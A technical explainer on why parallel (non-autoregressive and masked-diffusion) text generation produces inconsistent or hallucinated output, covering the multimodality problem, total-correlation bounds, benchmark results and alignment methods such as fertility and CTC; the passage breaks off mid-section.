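# Hallucination in Non-Autoregressive Generation: Why Parallel Decoding Produces Inconsistent Output and Which Designs Reduce It

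## What is non-autoregressive generation, and what counts as a hallucination in it?

Non-autoregressive (NAR) generation produces text by predicting several or all of the output's tokens in the same step. A token is the unit a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. Most language models are autoregressive (AR), meaning they write one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. NAR models first drew attention in machine translation, and researchers have since built them for speech recognition and, more recently, for general-purpose text generation. They are attractive because they are fast, but their characteristic fault is output whose tokens each look reasonable and yet do not fit together. Such output sometimes includes claims that are not in the input.

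### Two ways to split one probability

Both kinds of model assign a probability to an output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ given an input $x$, which may be a sentence to translate, a recording or a prompt. An AR model splits this probability with the chain rule:

$$p_{\text{AR}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

The chain rule is an identity, so the split itself loses nothing. Gu, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, deleted the earlier tokens from the condition and added a separate term for the length:

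$$p_{\text{NAR}}(y \mid x) = p_L(T \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{T} p(y_i \mid x)$$

When a model generates all tokens in parallel, each token depends only on the input. Multiplying the token probabilities together preserves the marginal distributions (the probabilities of each token by itself) but loses the joint distribution (the probabilities of whole combinations). The conditional total correlation measures this loss in bits. Gu and colleagues compare such a model to a panel of translators who each supply one word of a sentence without knowing which words the others chose.

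People accept that because predicting tokens in parallel can be faster. To generate text, an AR model needs one pass through its network per token, and the passes have to run in order. Training avoids this limit because the training data already supply every earlier token. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), when a system serves only a few users, moving the model's weights from memory to the processor takes far longer than the arithmetic does, so much of the chip sits idle. Predicting many tokens per pass uses that idle capacity.

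On an English–German test, Gu and colleagues' parallel model took 39 milliseconds per sentence. An AR model of equal size took 408 milliseconds when it picked the most likely token each time, and 607 with beam search, which tracks several candidate translations at once. The parallel model's translations were worse. It scored 26.5 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference, compared with 28.9 for the AR model without beam search.

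The trade-off between speed and quality is much the same nine years later. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind made by retraining its AR model Gemma 4, generates roughly 1,500 tokens a second on one H100 chip, while Gemma 4 generates 303 even with a drafting technique that speeds it up. But DiffusionGemma scores 80.6 on HiddenMath, a private set of mathematics problems, compared with 87.2 for Gemma 4. Its speed advantage also depends on light traffic. Beyond about 32 simultaneous users, Gemma 4 generates more tokens in total.

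Some fast methods are still autoregressive. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts a few tokens and the large AR model checks them all in one pass, discarding everything after the first token it rejects. *A Survey on Parallel Text Generation* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) counts this as autoregressive because no token depends on a later one. It classifies a method as NAR if a token's context may include positions to its right or a whole earlier draft.

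### Why length comes first

An AR model doesn't need to set its output length in advance, because it stops when it produces an end-of-sentence token. A one-shot NAR model fills all its positions at once, so it must first predict the output length $T$, using $p_L(T \mid x)$. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *What Have We Achieved on Non-autoregressive Translation?*, write the training penalty for length as $-\log p(T \mid x)$ and add it to the usual penalty for wrong tokens.

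Gu and colleagues got the length indirectly. Their model predicts a "fertility" for each source word, the number of output words it should account for, and the fertilities add up to $T$. The model then copies each source word that many times into the row of inputs from which it predicts the translation.

Predicting the wrong output length also causes errors. If the model predicts too many positions, it must still fill the extra ones, and can easily do so with repeated or unsupported words, while if it predicts too few, it has to omit some of the content. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training objective that lets a long sequence of predictions collapse into a shorter output, reduces the need to predict the exact length.

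### Three families of model

One-shot models apply the NAR formula literally, producing the whole output in one pass without revising it. They are the fastest family, and in Li and colleagues' translation tests they ran 13 to 16 times as fast as the AR baseline. They also show the fault most clearly. Given the sentence "I see wheelchairs bought and sold like used cars", Gu and colleagues' model produced German that translates back as "I see that chairs chairs and sold like cars sold". Their AR baseline also made an error, translating "bought and sold" as the German for "sold and sold".

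Other models run several passes, each of which revises or completes the previous output. Mask-Predict, a translation model from 2019, is the standard example. During training, it learns to predict a random subset of a translation's tokens from the source and the remaining tokens. To translate, it fills every position, masks the tokens with the lowest predicted probability, predicts those again using the rest, and repeats. Related models edit a draft by inserting and deleting tokens. The extra passes remove most of the speed advantage. Li and colleagues measured a Mask-Predict model at 2.4 to 2.7 times the speed of the AR baseline.

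Masked diffusion language models, such as the well-known open models LLaDA and Dream, apply the fill-in-the-blank idea to general text. Training replaces a randomly chosen share of the tokens in ordinary text, from a few to nearly all, with blanks and teaches the network to recover them. Zhang and colleagues group these models with Mask-Predict, which is fair as far as training goes, but the decoding differs in a way that matters a good deal for errors. Mask-Predict can blank out a token it has already placed, while the plain form of masked diffusion described in *Diffusion Language Model Parallel Decoding via Product-of-Experts Bridge* (2026) never changes a token once the model has filled it in.

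### The masked-diffusion loop

Generation starts from the prompt followed by a row of blanks. *PIG* (2026), a paper on speeding up these models, breaks each round into four moves:

1. Run the network once. For every blank it returns a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever tokens are already in place.
2. Select a subset $S$ of the blanks. A common rule takes the positions where the model is most confident.
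3. Choose a token for each position in $S$, either the likeliest one or a random draw from the distribution.
4. Commit those tokens, so that later rounds treat them as given.

The rounds repeat until no blanks remain. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the model generates the six tokens of "The cat naps on the desk" in three rounds. The first fills in "cat naps", the second adds "on" and "desk", and the third adds the two articles.

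Within a round, the model treats the tokens in $S$ as independent:

$$p(x_S \mid \text{context}) \approx \prod_{i \in S} p(x_i \mid \text{context})$$

This is the NAR formula with the committed tokens added to the condition. The size of $S$ controls how many tokens the model predicts in parallel. If $S$ holds every blank, the model is a one-shot model. If $S$ holds a single position, the approximation disappears and the model decodes sequentially, in any order, but needs one pass per token. Practical systems sit in between, and most of the trouble with diffusion models starts with how large they make $S$.

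Plain masked diffusion also has the length problem, since someone has to choose the number of blanks in advance. Many current systems avoid this by generating blocks from left to right and running the loop inside each block. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives variable-length output as one of the reasons for that design. DiffusionGemma also generates in blocks, each with 256 tokens and finished in about 12 passes on average. Unlike the loop above, it starts from random tokens instead of blanks, and any token in the block can still change in a later pass. Another branch runs diffusion over continuous numerical values instead of discrete tokens. Discrete methods had largely displaced it, but it is now coming back, according to Dieleman's *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026).

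### Three failures with one name

Papers on these models use "hallucination" for at least three things.

In translation and speech recognition, "hallucination" usually means content detached from the source. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) divide such output into fluent text with little or no relation to the source and "oscillatory" text that wrongly repeats words and phrases. They consider it much rarer in translation than in summarisation or question answering, possibly because translation is less open-ended, but they found rates well above 10 percent for some language directions. The systems they studied generate text sequentially, so detached content is not unique to parallel decoding.

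When people talk about hallucination in chatbots, they more often mean a statement that is false about the world. By that definition, a faithful translation of a false sentence counts as a hallucination even though it adds nothing to its source, while a summary that adds a true fact missing from the original does not, despite being unfaithful to its source.

The remaining failure, inconsistency, is particular to parallel decoding and occurs when tokens are each plausible but do not fit together. According to Google DeepMind, it arises because a token chosen in a given step can depend on all the text present before that step, but not on the other tokens chosen in the same step.

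An invented example shows how the three are connected. Suppose a model has to summarise this note: "Marie Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911." Two good summaries are "Curie won the physics prize in 1903" and "Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911". The model has to choose a field and a year, and the note supports each candidate word. If the model fills both positions in the same step, it may produce "Curie won the physics prize in 1911". This sentence is fluent, but the note doesn't support it and it is false, so one inconsistency has caused the other two failures.

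A model that chooses between "had won" and "was awarded" in the same way can mix the two phrases. It may produce "Curie was won the physics prize", which is ungrammatical but misleads nobody. It may also produce "Curie had awarded the physics prize", which is grammatical but wrongly means that Curie gave the prize instead of receiving it. The decoding procedure does not distinguish the harmless error from the harmful one.

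Because hallucination and inconsistency overlap only partly, it is clearer to keep "hallucination" for content that the input or the facts do not support, and to use "inconsistency" for output whose parts do not fit together. A hallucination can be internally consistent. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper, a sequential speech recogniser, transcribed a recording of the words "ripped ocean jumper" as "Thank you."

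Papers differ on whether repetition counts as hallucination. Guerreiro and colleagues class it as hallucination. Atwany and colleagues separate "oscillation error" from "hallucination error" in their detailed labelling scheme. Google DeepMind lists endless runs of "the the the" among DiffusionGemma's known faults, calls them stuttering, and attributes them to the small number of passes. The same output can therefore raise the hallucination rate in one paper but not in another.

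### How researchers count them

Speech researchers mostly report word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Every wrong word counts equally, however much it changes the meaning. Atwany and colleagues give an example in which "hungry action hippos fruit" was transcribed as "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?" The word error rate is 75 percent, but human annotators judged the errors to be mishearing, not hallucination. An invented drug name in a hundred-word medical note is more worrying, yet it adds only one percentage point.

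Atwany and colleagues proposed the hallucination error rate to close this gap. A language model, GPT-4o mini, compares each transcript with the correct one and labels it as a hallucination, another kind of error, or no error. The rate is the share of examples labeled as hallucinations, so an example counts once whether the system invented one word or the whole line. The result also depends on how the model is instructed to classify repetition. To check the model's labels against human judgment, the researchers collected 500 outputs, keeping only those with a word error rate above 60 percent. This is a fair test of the model on very poor transcripts, but it provides much less evidence about whether the model can detect a single invented word in a good one.

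A simpler automatic measure for translation is the share of output tokens that a word aligner matches to no source word. This detects surplus content without a reference translation, but it also penalises ordinary differences between languages. For example, Gu and colleagues align both words of "Danke schön" with "Thank" and neither with "you". With that alignment, "you" would have no source in a translation from German to English, so half of a correct output would be counted as surplus. The measure also misses a badly wrong word if the aligner links it to a source word.

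When there is no source text to compare the output with, researchers ask questions with known answers and report the share of answers that are false. A model that declines every question would score zero on this measure. A false answer may also come from a gap in what the model learned rather than from parallel decoding. The cleanest way to isolate the effect of parallel decoding is to keep the same weights and change only the number of tokens committed per step. DiffusionGemma allows a close version of this test because it can also write one token at a time with a minor loss of quality.

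Human error annotation is the most informative measure and the most expensive, so samples tend to be small. Li and colleagues had three translators mark errors under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics scheme, which records the type and severity of each error and combines them into a weighted total. The annotators caught repeated phrases that BLEU easily misses. But the scheme's closest category to hallucination is "addition", and when Li and colleagues examined one parallel model's additions, they found that these came from repetition. A high addition count can therefore reflect either invented content or only repetition, and someone has to read the sentences to tell which.

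## Why does choosing tokens independently produce inconsistent text?

A parallel model can get the probability of every single word right and still write nonsense, because those probabilities do not record which words go together. Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?*, give a very small example. Two blanks should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with probability one half. At the first blank, "New" and "Los" are then equally likely, and so are "York" and "Angeles" at the second. A model that outputs exactly these marginals has made no mistake about either position. But if it fills both blanks in the same step, it is flipping two separate coins:

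| Output | True probability | Probability with independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Los Angeles | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 1/4 |
| Los York | 0 | 1/4 |

Choosing the two words independently produces a city that does not exist half the time. Filling one blank before predicting the other avoids this, since "York" has probability 1 once "New" is in place. The problem can't be detected from the marginals alone, because they would also be 50/50 for each blank if the words were unrelated and all four combinations were valid.

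Always taking the likeliest word at each position can produce inconsistent text more often than drawing words at random. Suppose the text should read "New York" with probability 30 percent, "New Orleans" with 30 and "Los Angeles" with 40 (invented numbers). The likeliest first word is "New", at 60 percent, and the likeliest second word is "Angeles", at 40, so a model that takes the top choice at each blank writes "New Angeles" every time. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu, 2026) shows this happening in a pretrained diffusion model. When the prompt limited the answer to "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars" and left two blanks, the likeliest pair under parallel decoding was "Harry Wars".

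### The multimodality problem

Translation models have the same problem whenever a sentence has more than one good translation. "Thank you" can become "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German. If a one-shot model gives both some probability, the first word can be "Danke" or "Vielen" and the second can be "schön" or "Dank". Multiplying the marginals then gives some probability to "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön" too, whatever the model's weights are. Gu and colleagues named this the multimodality problem. A mode here is a peak in a probability distribution, such as one acceptable translation, not a type of data such as images or audio. If the two translations are equally likely, as *Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (2022) assumes, the probabilities are the same as in the cities example.

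*Fully Non-autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (Gu and Kong, 2020) illustrates the problem with a corpus of only two sentences, AB and BA. A one-shot model trained on this corpus also gives probability to AA and BB, which are not in it. So the errors need not come from bad training examples, and more examples of the same kind would not remove them.

Ordinary training favours the mixture because it maximises likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the training text. Suppose a model instead puts 90 percent on both "New" and "York". It writes a nonexistent city 18 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an even split. But it gives "Los Angeles", which is half of the data, a probability of just 1 percent, and its average training loss rises from 2 bits to about 3.5. Likelihood training would therefore push the model back to the even split, despite the higher error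 rate.

In *On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) observed this conflict in a real translation model. They continued training one checkpoint in two ways. Plain likelihood training improved the likelihood but lowered the BLEU score. Combining methods that make the training task less ambiguous raised BLEU, although the resulting model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts reference text, was about ten times as high.

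### Measuring the loss in bits

For an output $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ and an input $X$, the conditional total correlation is the sum of the single-token entropies minus the joint entropy:

$$C(Y \mid X) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(y_i \mid X) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Entropy, $H$, is the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome. Each word of the city name takes one bit by itself, and the whole name also takes one bit, because the first word determines the second. So $C = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit. $C$ is never negative, and it is zero only when the tokens are independent given the input.

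Huang and colleagues proved that $C$ is a floor for one-step generation. They measured a model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to describe real data with a code built for the model's distribution. For a one-shot model this error splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{data}} \,\|\, P_\theta) = C(Y \mid X) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{data}}(y_i \mid X) \,\|\, P_\theta(y_i \mid X)\big)$$

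The sum on the right measures how wrong the model's marginals are. It cannot be negative, and it vanishes if every marginal is exact. What remains is $C$, which depends on the data and not on the model's parameters $\theta$. Hence the bound:

$$\min_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{data}} \,\|\, P_\theta) \ge C(Y \mid X)$$

$C$ limits how often visible errors occur. If the marginals are exact, an independent draw produces a possible output with probability at least $2^{-C}$. For the two cities, this probability is exactly $2^{-1}$, or one half.

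Nobody can calculate $C$ exactly for natural language because the true distribution is unknown. Huang and colleagues estimated it with a trained network on two translation datasets. They also made two artificial datasets in which the model had to restore a damaged English sentence. In the first, half of the words had been replaced with random ones. The second had the same replacements, and a tenth of the words were also missing.

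| Dataset | Estimated $C$ (bits) | AR model, BLEU | One-shot NAR model, BLEU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2.50 | 27.11 | 11.79 | 15.32 |
| English–Romanian | 2.20 | 33.70 | 23.72 | 9.98 |
| Restoring replaced and missing words | 1.51 | 20.97 | 15.31 | 5.66 |
| Restoring replaced words | 0.92 | 26.96 | 26.61 | 0.35 |

The gap shrinks as $C$ does, and it nearly disappears at the bottom of the table. The comparison covers only four datasets, and a BLEU point does not mean quite the same thing on each, so Huang and colleagues also tested how small an AR model could be and still match the parallel one. It needed only 2 to 3 percent as many parameters on English–German, but at least 27 percent on the easiest dataset.

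### Spreading the output over several steps

Most current systems take several steps, so the one-step bound is too pessimistic for them. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, extended it. Let a decoder fill the set of positions $S_1$ first, then $S_2$, and so on up to $S_T$. The total loss is at least

$$\mathcal{L}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\, C(S_t \mid X, S_1, \dots, S_{t-1}) \,\big]$$

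Each step adds to the bound the dependence among the tokens it commits together, given everything already in place. With a single step, $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the original $C(Y \mid X)$. With one token per step, the bound is zero because no tokens are committed together. Between these limits, the lowest achievable bound never rises as the number of steps grows, because splitting a set of tokens across two steps lets the model condition the second half on the first.

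The loss depends on which tokens are chosen together as well as on the number of steps. Suppose a phrase has the form "from ___ ___ to ___ ___", where each pair of blanks is independently "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. A decoder that fills in two tokens per step could complete the departure city and then the destination, losing one bit at each step. Or it could fill in the first word of both cities and then the second word of both, losing nothing.

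*Optimal inference schedules for masked diffusion models* (Chen, Cong and Li, 2025) gives an exact formula for the expected loss of decoders that pick positions at random. The formula uses a curve, $Z_j$, the average information that $j-1$ randomly chosen tokens carry about one more token. The curve starts at zero and never falls. When a decoder fills several blanks in one step, it predicts all of them with the information available at the start of that step, as if the curve stayed flat until the step ended. The loss is the area between the real curve and the resulting staircase. Large steps therefore add little loss where the curve is level and much more where it climbs.

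Chen and colleagues proved that if the total correlation stays small as the text gets longer, a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the length can be enough, provided the decoder knows roughly how strong the correlation is. They also proved that no single decoder can use far fewer steps than tokens on every kind of data, even if it knows that the text is either purely random symbols or codewords of a certain error-correcting code. The symbols in such a code look random until enough of them are visible to determine the rest.

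### Lists whose cost can be calculated

Kang and colleagues tested the bound on four operations for which $C$ has an exact value, each applied to a list of $n$ items. Copy repeats the list. Replace Index replaces the item at a stated position with a new one. Replace Random replaces one item anywhere in the list, and Shuffle puts the items in a random order.

For Copy and Replace Index, the input determines every output token, so $C = 0$ and an ideal model can write the whole answer at once. Replace Random looks easier than Replace Index, since any position will do, but for a parallel model it is harder. Each position should take the new item with probability $1/n$, and exactly one of them must. The loss is

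$$C = (n-1)\,[\log_2 n - \log_2 (n-1)]$$

which approaches $\log_2 e \approx 1.44$ bits as the list grows. If the model draws every position at once, it makes exactly one replacement with probability $((n-1)/n)^{n-1}$, which approaches $1/e$, or 37 percent. If it takes the likeliest token everywhere, it keeps every original item and always fails.

Shuffle is much worse. An item placed in one position must not appear in any other, and the loss has no ceiling:

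$$C = n \log_2 n - \log_2 (n!)$$

Committing only two tokens per step does not rescue it. With $m$ items left to place, two independent draws pick the same item with probability $1/m$. The decoder has to get through every such step without a collision, and at the last step, with two items left, it fails half the time. Its overall chance of success is $(n-1)!!/n!!$ for even $n$, where the double factorial multiplies every second number. That tends to zero, though slowly. The formulas give these values:

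| List length | Replace Random: $C$ (bits) | Replace Random: success in one step | Shuffle: $C$ (bits) | Shuffle: success in one step | Shuffle: success at two tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 42% | 3.4 | 9.4% | 38% |
| 10 | 1.37 | 39% | 11.4 | 0.04% | 25% |
| 20 | 1.41 | 38% | 25.4 | below 0.001% | 18% |
| 100 | 1.44 | 37% | 139.6 | below 0.001% | 8% |

Shuffle also shows why the best step sizes depend on the task. Decoding two tokens in the same step adds almost no error at the start of a long list but a full bit at the end, so a decoder should take its large steps first. Many diffusion models instead use cosine or log-linear schedules, which start with small steps and enlarge them.

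Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaDA 1.5, a later version of LLaDA, on each operation. They supplied the brackets and commas, so the model had to fill in only the items. The results closely matched the formulas. Shuffle accuracy fell towards zero on longer lists whenever the model generated more than one token per step, and fell fastest when it generated all of them at once. Replace Random succeeded at the predicted rate of about $1/e$ when the model sampled all positions at once. When the model instead chose the most likely token at each position, accuracy was one half at two tokens per step and zero when it filled all positions in a single step.

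### From lists to sentences and puzzles

The formulas assume an ideal model and a simplified task. ParallelBench, a benchmark by Kang and colleagues, has 17 tasks that are more realistic. Ten present list operations as requests about a queue of customers, five require short pieces of writing, and two are puzzles.

With queues of three to six people, LLaDA 1.5 behaved much as the theory suggests. When it generated one token at a time, it was almost always right when replacing a random customer, but right less than half the time when replacing the customer at a given position. As it generated more tokens per step, its accuracy fell sharply on the random task but held steady on the given-position task.

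For the writing tasks, a grammar checker marked each output as correct or not. Nearly all outputs passed when LLaDA 1.5 wrote one token at a time. Parallel decoding damaged paraphrases least, because the original sentence limits the choice of words. It did more damage to sentences the model had to build around four related words, and most when the words were unrelated, such as "algorithm", "river", "symphony" and "moss". At two tokens per step, 95 percent of the paraphrases passed but only 72 percent of the sentences from unrelated words did. Summaries fit this pattern less well, since only 77 percent passed even though they are also based on a source text. Scores on ROUGE-L and BERTScore, two common measures of similarity to a reference text, barely fell.

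When LLaDA 1.5 generated two tokens per step, it wrote "she drinks drinks after dinner" in a summary and "an disrespectful student" in a paraphrase. When shuffling a queue that included Jessica Martin and Tyler Lopez, it listed "Jessica Lopez" and "Tyler Martin". Nobody in the queue had those names, so they are hallucinations as well as inconsistencies.

The theory was tested on four-by-four Sudokus and Latin squares, in which no symbol may repeat in a row or column. A Sudoku starts with some cells filled in and has one solution, so $C = 0$. A Latin square starts empty and has many solutions, so the cells must all belong to the same one. LLaDA 1.5 did better on Latin squares than on Sudokus when it wrote one token at a time, but lost that advantage as parallelism increased. At two tokens per step, Dream solved 95 percent of the Sudokus and 35 percent of the Latin squares.

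But Mercury, a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs, showed the opposite pattern, solving 11 percent of the Sudokus and 59 percent of the Latin squares. The Sudokus were probably too hard for it regardless of parallel decoding. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an AR model that cannot suffer from parallel decoding, solved 98 percent of the Latin squares but only 21 percent of the Sudokus. $C = 0$ means that an ideal model loses nothing by working in parallel, but a real model may still be unable to do the task.

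Mercury fits the theory better on queues of 5 to 20 people. Reversing a queue has one correct answer, while shuffling accepts almost any order, and the AR models that Kang and colleagues tested generally did better at shuffling. Mercury reversed queues almost perfectly at every length, but its shuffling got worse as the queues grew. With 15 people, it scored 100 percent on reversing and 92 percent on shuffling. The shuffling score still equals that of the small AR model Llama 3.2 3B, and a decoder that placed two whole names at a time, choosing each independently of the other, would succeed only about a third of the time. Inception Labs does not disclose how many tokens Mercury commits per step, so the contrast between the tasks is better evidence than the shuffling score. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025.

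Kang and colleagues also compared rules for deciding which blanks to fill first, and none was best on every task. Starting with the positions where the model was most confident beat a random choice on reversing and on replacing a given customer, where the model's own mistakes were the main danger. A random choice did better on shuffling and random replacement.

Confidence thresholds, which commit every token whose probability exceeds a set value, have a similar weakness. If an ideal model has to replace one of ten names at random, it is 90 percent sure that each name should stay. A threshold of 80 percent therefore commits all ten original names at once, and no name is replaced. In Shuffle, no position passes that threshold until a single blank is left, so the same setting fills one position at a time and always succeeds. Generating in short blocks from left to right improved results on the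 queue tasks but worsened them on the writing tasks.

*Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) tested current parallel methods on mathematics and coding problems under several prompt templates, which vary the wording around a question. None reliably kept the accuracy of one-token decoding across all the templates. A decoding rule that looks harmless with one template may therefore reduce accuracy with another.

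### What training can and cannot fix

A parallel model can give a wrong answer because its marginals are bad or because it combines good marginals into an inconsistent output. Kang and colleagues' fine-tuning results separate these causes clearly. After training on 20,000 examples per task, LLaDA 1.5 went from below 50 percent accuracy to nearly 100 percent at replacing a given customer, and its accuracy stayed there when decoding in parallel. It also became nearly perfect at shuffling and random replacement when decoding one token at a time, but its accuracy on both still fell sharply when decoding in parallel, because training had fixed the marginals but not the errors from combining them.

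Marginal errors can also grow when a model decodes more tokens in parallel. On the Copy task, which has $C = 0$, LLaDA 1.5 copied queues of 21 to 24 people well one token at a time, but its accuracy fell sharply as it committed more tokens per step. A drop in accuracy under parallel decoding therefore does not prove that dependence between tokens was lost.

The problem also occurs outside diffusion models. Medusa, a form of speculative decoding, adds small prediction heads to an AR model to draft the next few tokens. When Kang and colleagues made the model accept these drafts without checking them, quality dropped as soon as it committed two tokens at a time instead of one, even on the Copy task.

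Huang and colleagues estimated that their English–German one-shot model, trained on the original translations, had a divergence of 4.41 from the data. The floor, $C$, was 2.50. By this rough estimate, more than half of the model's error could not have been removed by any training on those data.

Knowledge distillation changes the training data by replacing human translations with the outputs of an AR model, which vary less. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it raised BLEU from 11.79 to 20.87 and lowered the divergence to 2.42, slightly below the floor for the original data. This does not contradict the theorem, because the distilled data has a different distribution with a lower $C$.

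Simplifying the target too much can make translations worse. Another method loosens the matching between predicted and reference words. With a setting that allowed a lot of distortion, it cut the divergence to 0.78, but BLEU was only 18.56, worse than with distillation alone. The model had learned to predict its targets well, but the targets had become less like real translations.

Context can also lower $C$ at decoding time. When Kang and colleagues asked LLaDA 1.5 to reason step by step before answering, parallel decoding did less damage because the reasoning had already determined much of the answer. But this took eight times as many output tokens, which defeats the purpose of a fast decoder. Letting the model revise committed tokens without extra training did not improve results on the queue tasks.

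These results do not show how much tokens depend on one another in the ordinary text a deployed model handles. For LLaDA's base model, Asadov and colleagues estimate that the dependence among four adjacent tokens averages between about 2 and 5 bits, depending on how much of the surrounding text is visible.

### Fluent text needs fewer steps than correct text

The number of steps needed depends on what counts as success. *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) analyses masked diffusion under two standards. One is perplexity, which averages over tokens and roughly tracks fluency. The other is the sequence error rate, the probability that an output contains any error that makes it impossible in the target language.

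Their result for fluency is encouraging. They considered n-gram languages, in which each token depends only on the $n-1$ tokens before it. If the model has learned its marginals well, the number of steps it needs to get within a given distance of the best possible perplexity does not depend on the length of the text.

The result is the reverse for whole-sequence correctness. Feng and colleagues constructed a hidden Markov model, a simple language in which an unseen state changes from token to token and determines which tokens can appear. They proved that more than half of the outputs contain an error when the number of steps is a certain fixed fraction of the sequence length. To keep errors rare, the number of steps has to grow at least in proportion to the length, as it does for an AR model. Each diffusion step also takes more computation than an AR step, because the network processes the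 whole sequence again, so the speed advantage disappears.

The two results are compatible because one standard averages over tokens and the other requires every token to be right. Suppose each token from a fast decoder has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong. These errors hardly affect the average, however long the text is. But a text of 100 tokens has only a 37 percent chance of containing no errors, and a text of 1,000 tokens has about a 0.004 percent chance.

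The theorem about correctness is a worst case, since it shows that one such language exists, not that every reasoning task behaves like it. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) gives a more general result that points the same way. Its upper limit on the sampling error grows with the information each token shares with the rest of the text, summed over all tokens. If each token shares about the same amount however long the text is, the total grows with length, and so does the number of steps needed to keep this limit at a given level. Chen and colleagues' cases with logarithmic growth are exceptions because their total correlation, or a related quantity, stays small.

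Feng and colleagues tested their theory on artificial languages with sequences of up to 512 tokens. With about 64 steps, their model matched the perplexity of an AR model and ran 1.57 times as fast. The sequence error rate fell much more slowly, and even at 2,048 steps, four times the maximum length, it had not reached the AR model's zero. Their decoder randomly selects which blanks to fill at each step, so it still fills some tokens in the same step even with that many steps. Imperfect training may also explain part of the remaining gap.

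Their results on real text are more tentative. A small diffusion model writing passages of 1,024 tokens matched the perplexity of GPT-2 medium, an AR model of similar size, in 32 steps and at 2.28 times the speed. Another diffusion model, with 1.1 billion parameters, was tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell sharply when it used fewer steps than the answer had tokens. Both models are very small by current standards, and the mathematics model was not compared with a closely matched AR model.

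*Sumi* (2026), which describes a newer diffusion model that starts from random tokens instead of blanks, reports a similar test on 30 questions per task. GSM8K accuracy fell as soon as the model committed two tokens per step. On two coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, the model's score stayed within one or two questions of its one-token score at up to four tokens per step. Programs also have to be correct as a whole, so strict marking cannot be the only reason mathematics accuracy fell first. The difference is only suggestive with samples this small, but one possible explanation is that the tokens of a short program constrain one another less than the steps of a calculation do.

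## How does aligning the output with the input constrain a parallel model?

Parallel decoding loses nothing when the input determines every output token, as in the Copy task. A translation is less constrained, but each of its words usually corresponds to part of the source sentence. If a model first determines which part each position should translate, fewer combinations of words are possible and the tokens depend less on one another. Several translation models build in such an alignment. They differ in how tightly it ties the output to the source, and none removes the dependence between tokens entirely.

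### Copying each source word

The fertilities in Gu and colleagues' model set the output length, but their main purpose was to reduce the multimodality problem. For the input "Thank you." with its full stop, the fertilities 2, 0 and 1 tell the model to copy "Thank" twice, leave out "you" and copy the full stop once. The model then translates the row "Thank Thank ." in parallel, one output word per position. If $f_j$ is the fertility of source word $j$ and $x\{f\}$ is the copied row, the probability of a translation is

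$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{f} \; \prod_{j} p(f_j \mid x) \; \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x\{f\})$$

The sum runs over all fertility sequences that add up to the length of $y$. There are far too many of these to compute the sum when translating, so the model usually picks the most likely fertility for each word.

Once the fertilities are fixed, the model only chooses how to translate each source word. The fertility sequence 2, 0, 1 rules out the one-word translation "Danke." but allows both "Danke schön." and "Vielen Dank.", so the model can still mix them into "Danke Dank." If the two are equally likely, one bit of dependence remains between the first and second words. Gu and colleagues considered adding word order to the plan, which would make the final step trivial but move all the difficulty into predicting the plan.

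The model also predicts the fertilities independently of one another, so the plan itself can be inconsistent. The model learns them from a word aligner, a statistical program that links each word of a translation to the source word it most likely came from.

Gu and colleagues compared copying source words according to their fertilities with copying them at an even pace. Fertilities raised BLEU by roughly two to four points, depending on the training data. The evenly copied version was given the correct output length, so the gain came from information about where the words belong, not just their number.

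Different fertilities also lead to different translations. For one Romanian sentence, eight sampled fertility sequences gave translations ranging from "solutions on this kind are done" to "work is being done on solutions like this". An AR model can score all the candidates in parallel and pick the best. With 100 candidates per sentence, this raised BLEU by 1.6 points on the English–German test, but each sentence took more than six times as long.

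### A longer row with blanks

Even with good fertilities, ordinary training compares the output with the reference position by position. If the reference is "thank you very much" and the model predicts "I thank you very", all four positions count as wrong, although three of the words are correct and in the right order. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) removes this penalty. Alex Graves and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for data such as speech, where nobody has marked which stretch of sound belongs to which label. Saharia, Saxena and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation with Latent Alignments*, adapted it to translation in three steps:

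1. Stretch the source to a fixed multiple of its length. They doubled it, so a source of two tokens gives a row of four positions.
2. Predict one symbol for every position in parallel. A symbol is either an ordinary token or a blank, written "_".
3. Collapse the row by merging neighbouring copies of the same token and then deleting the blanks.

Many rows collapse to the same output. Li and colleagues give the first two rows below as examples for "thank you":

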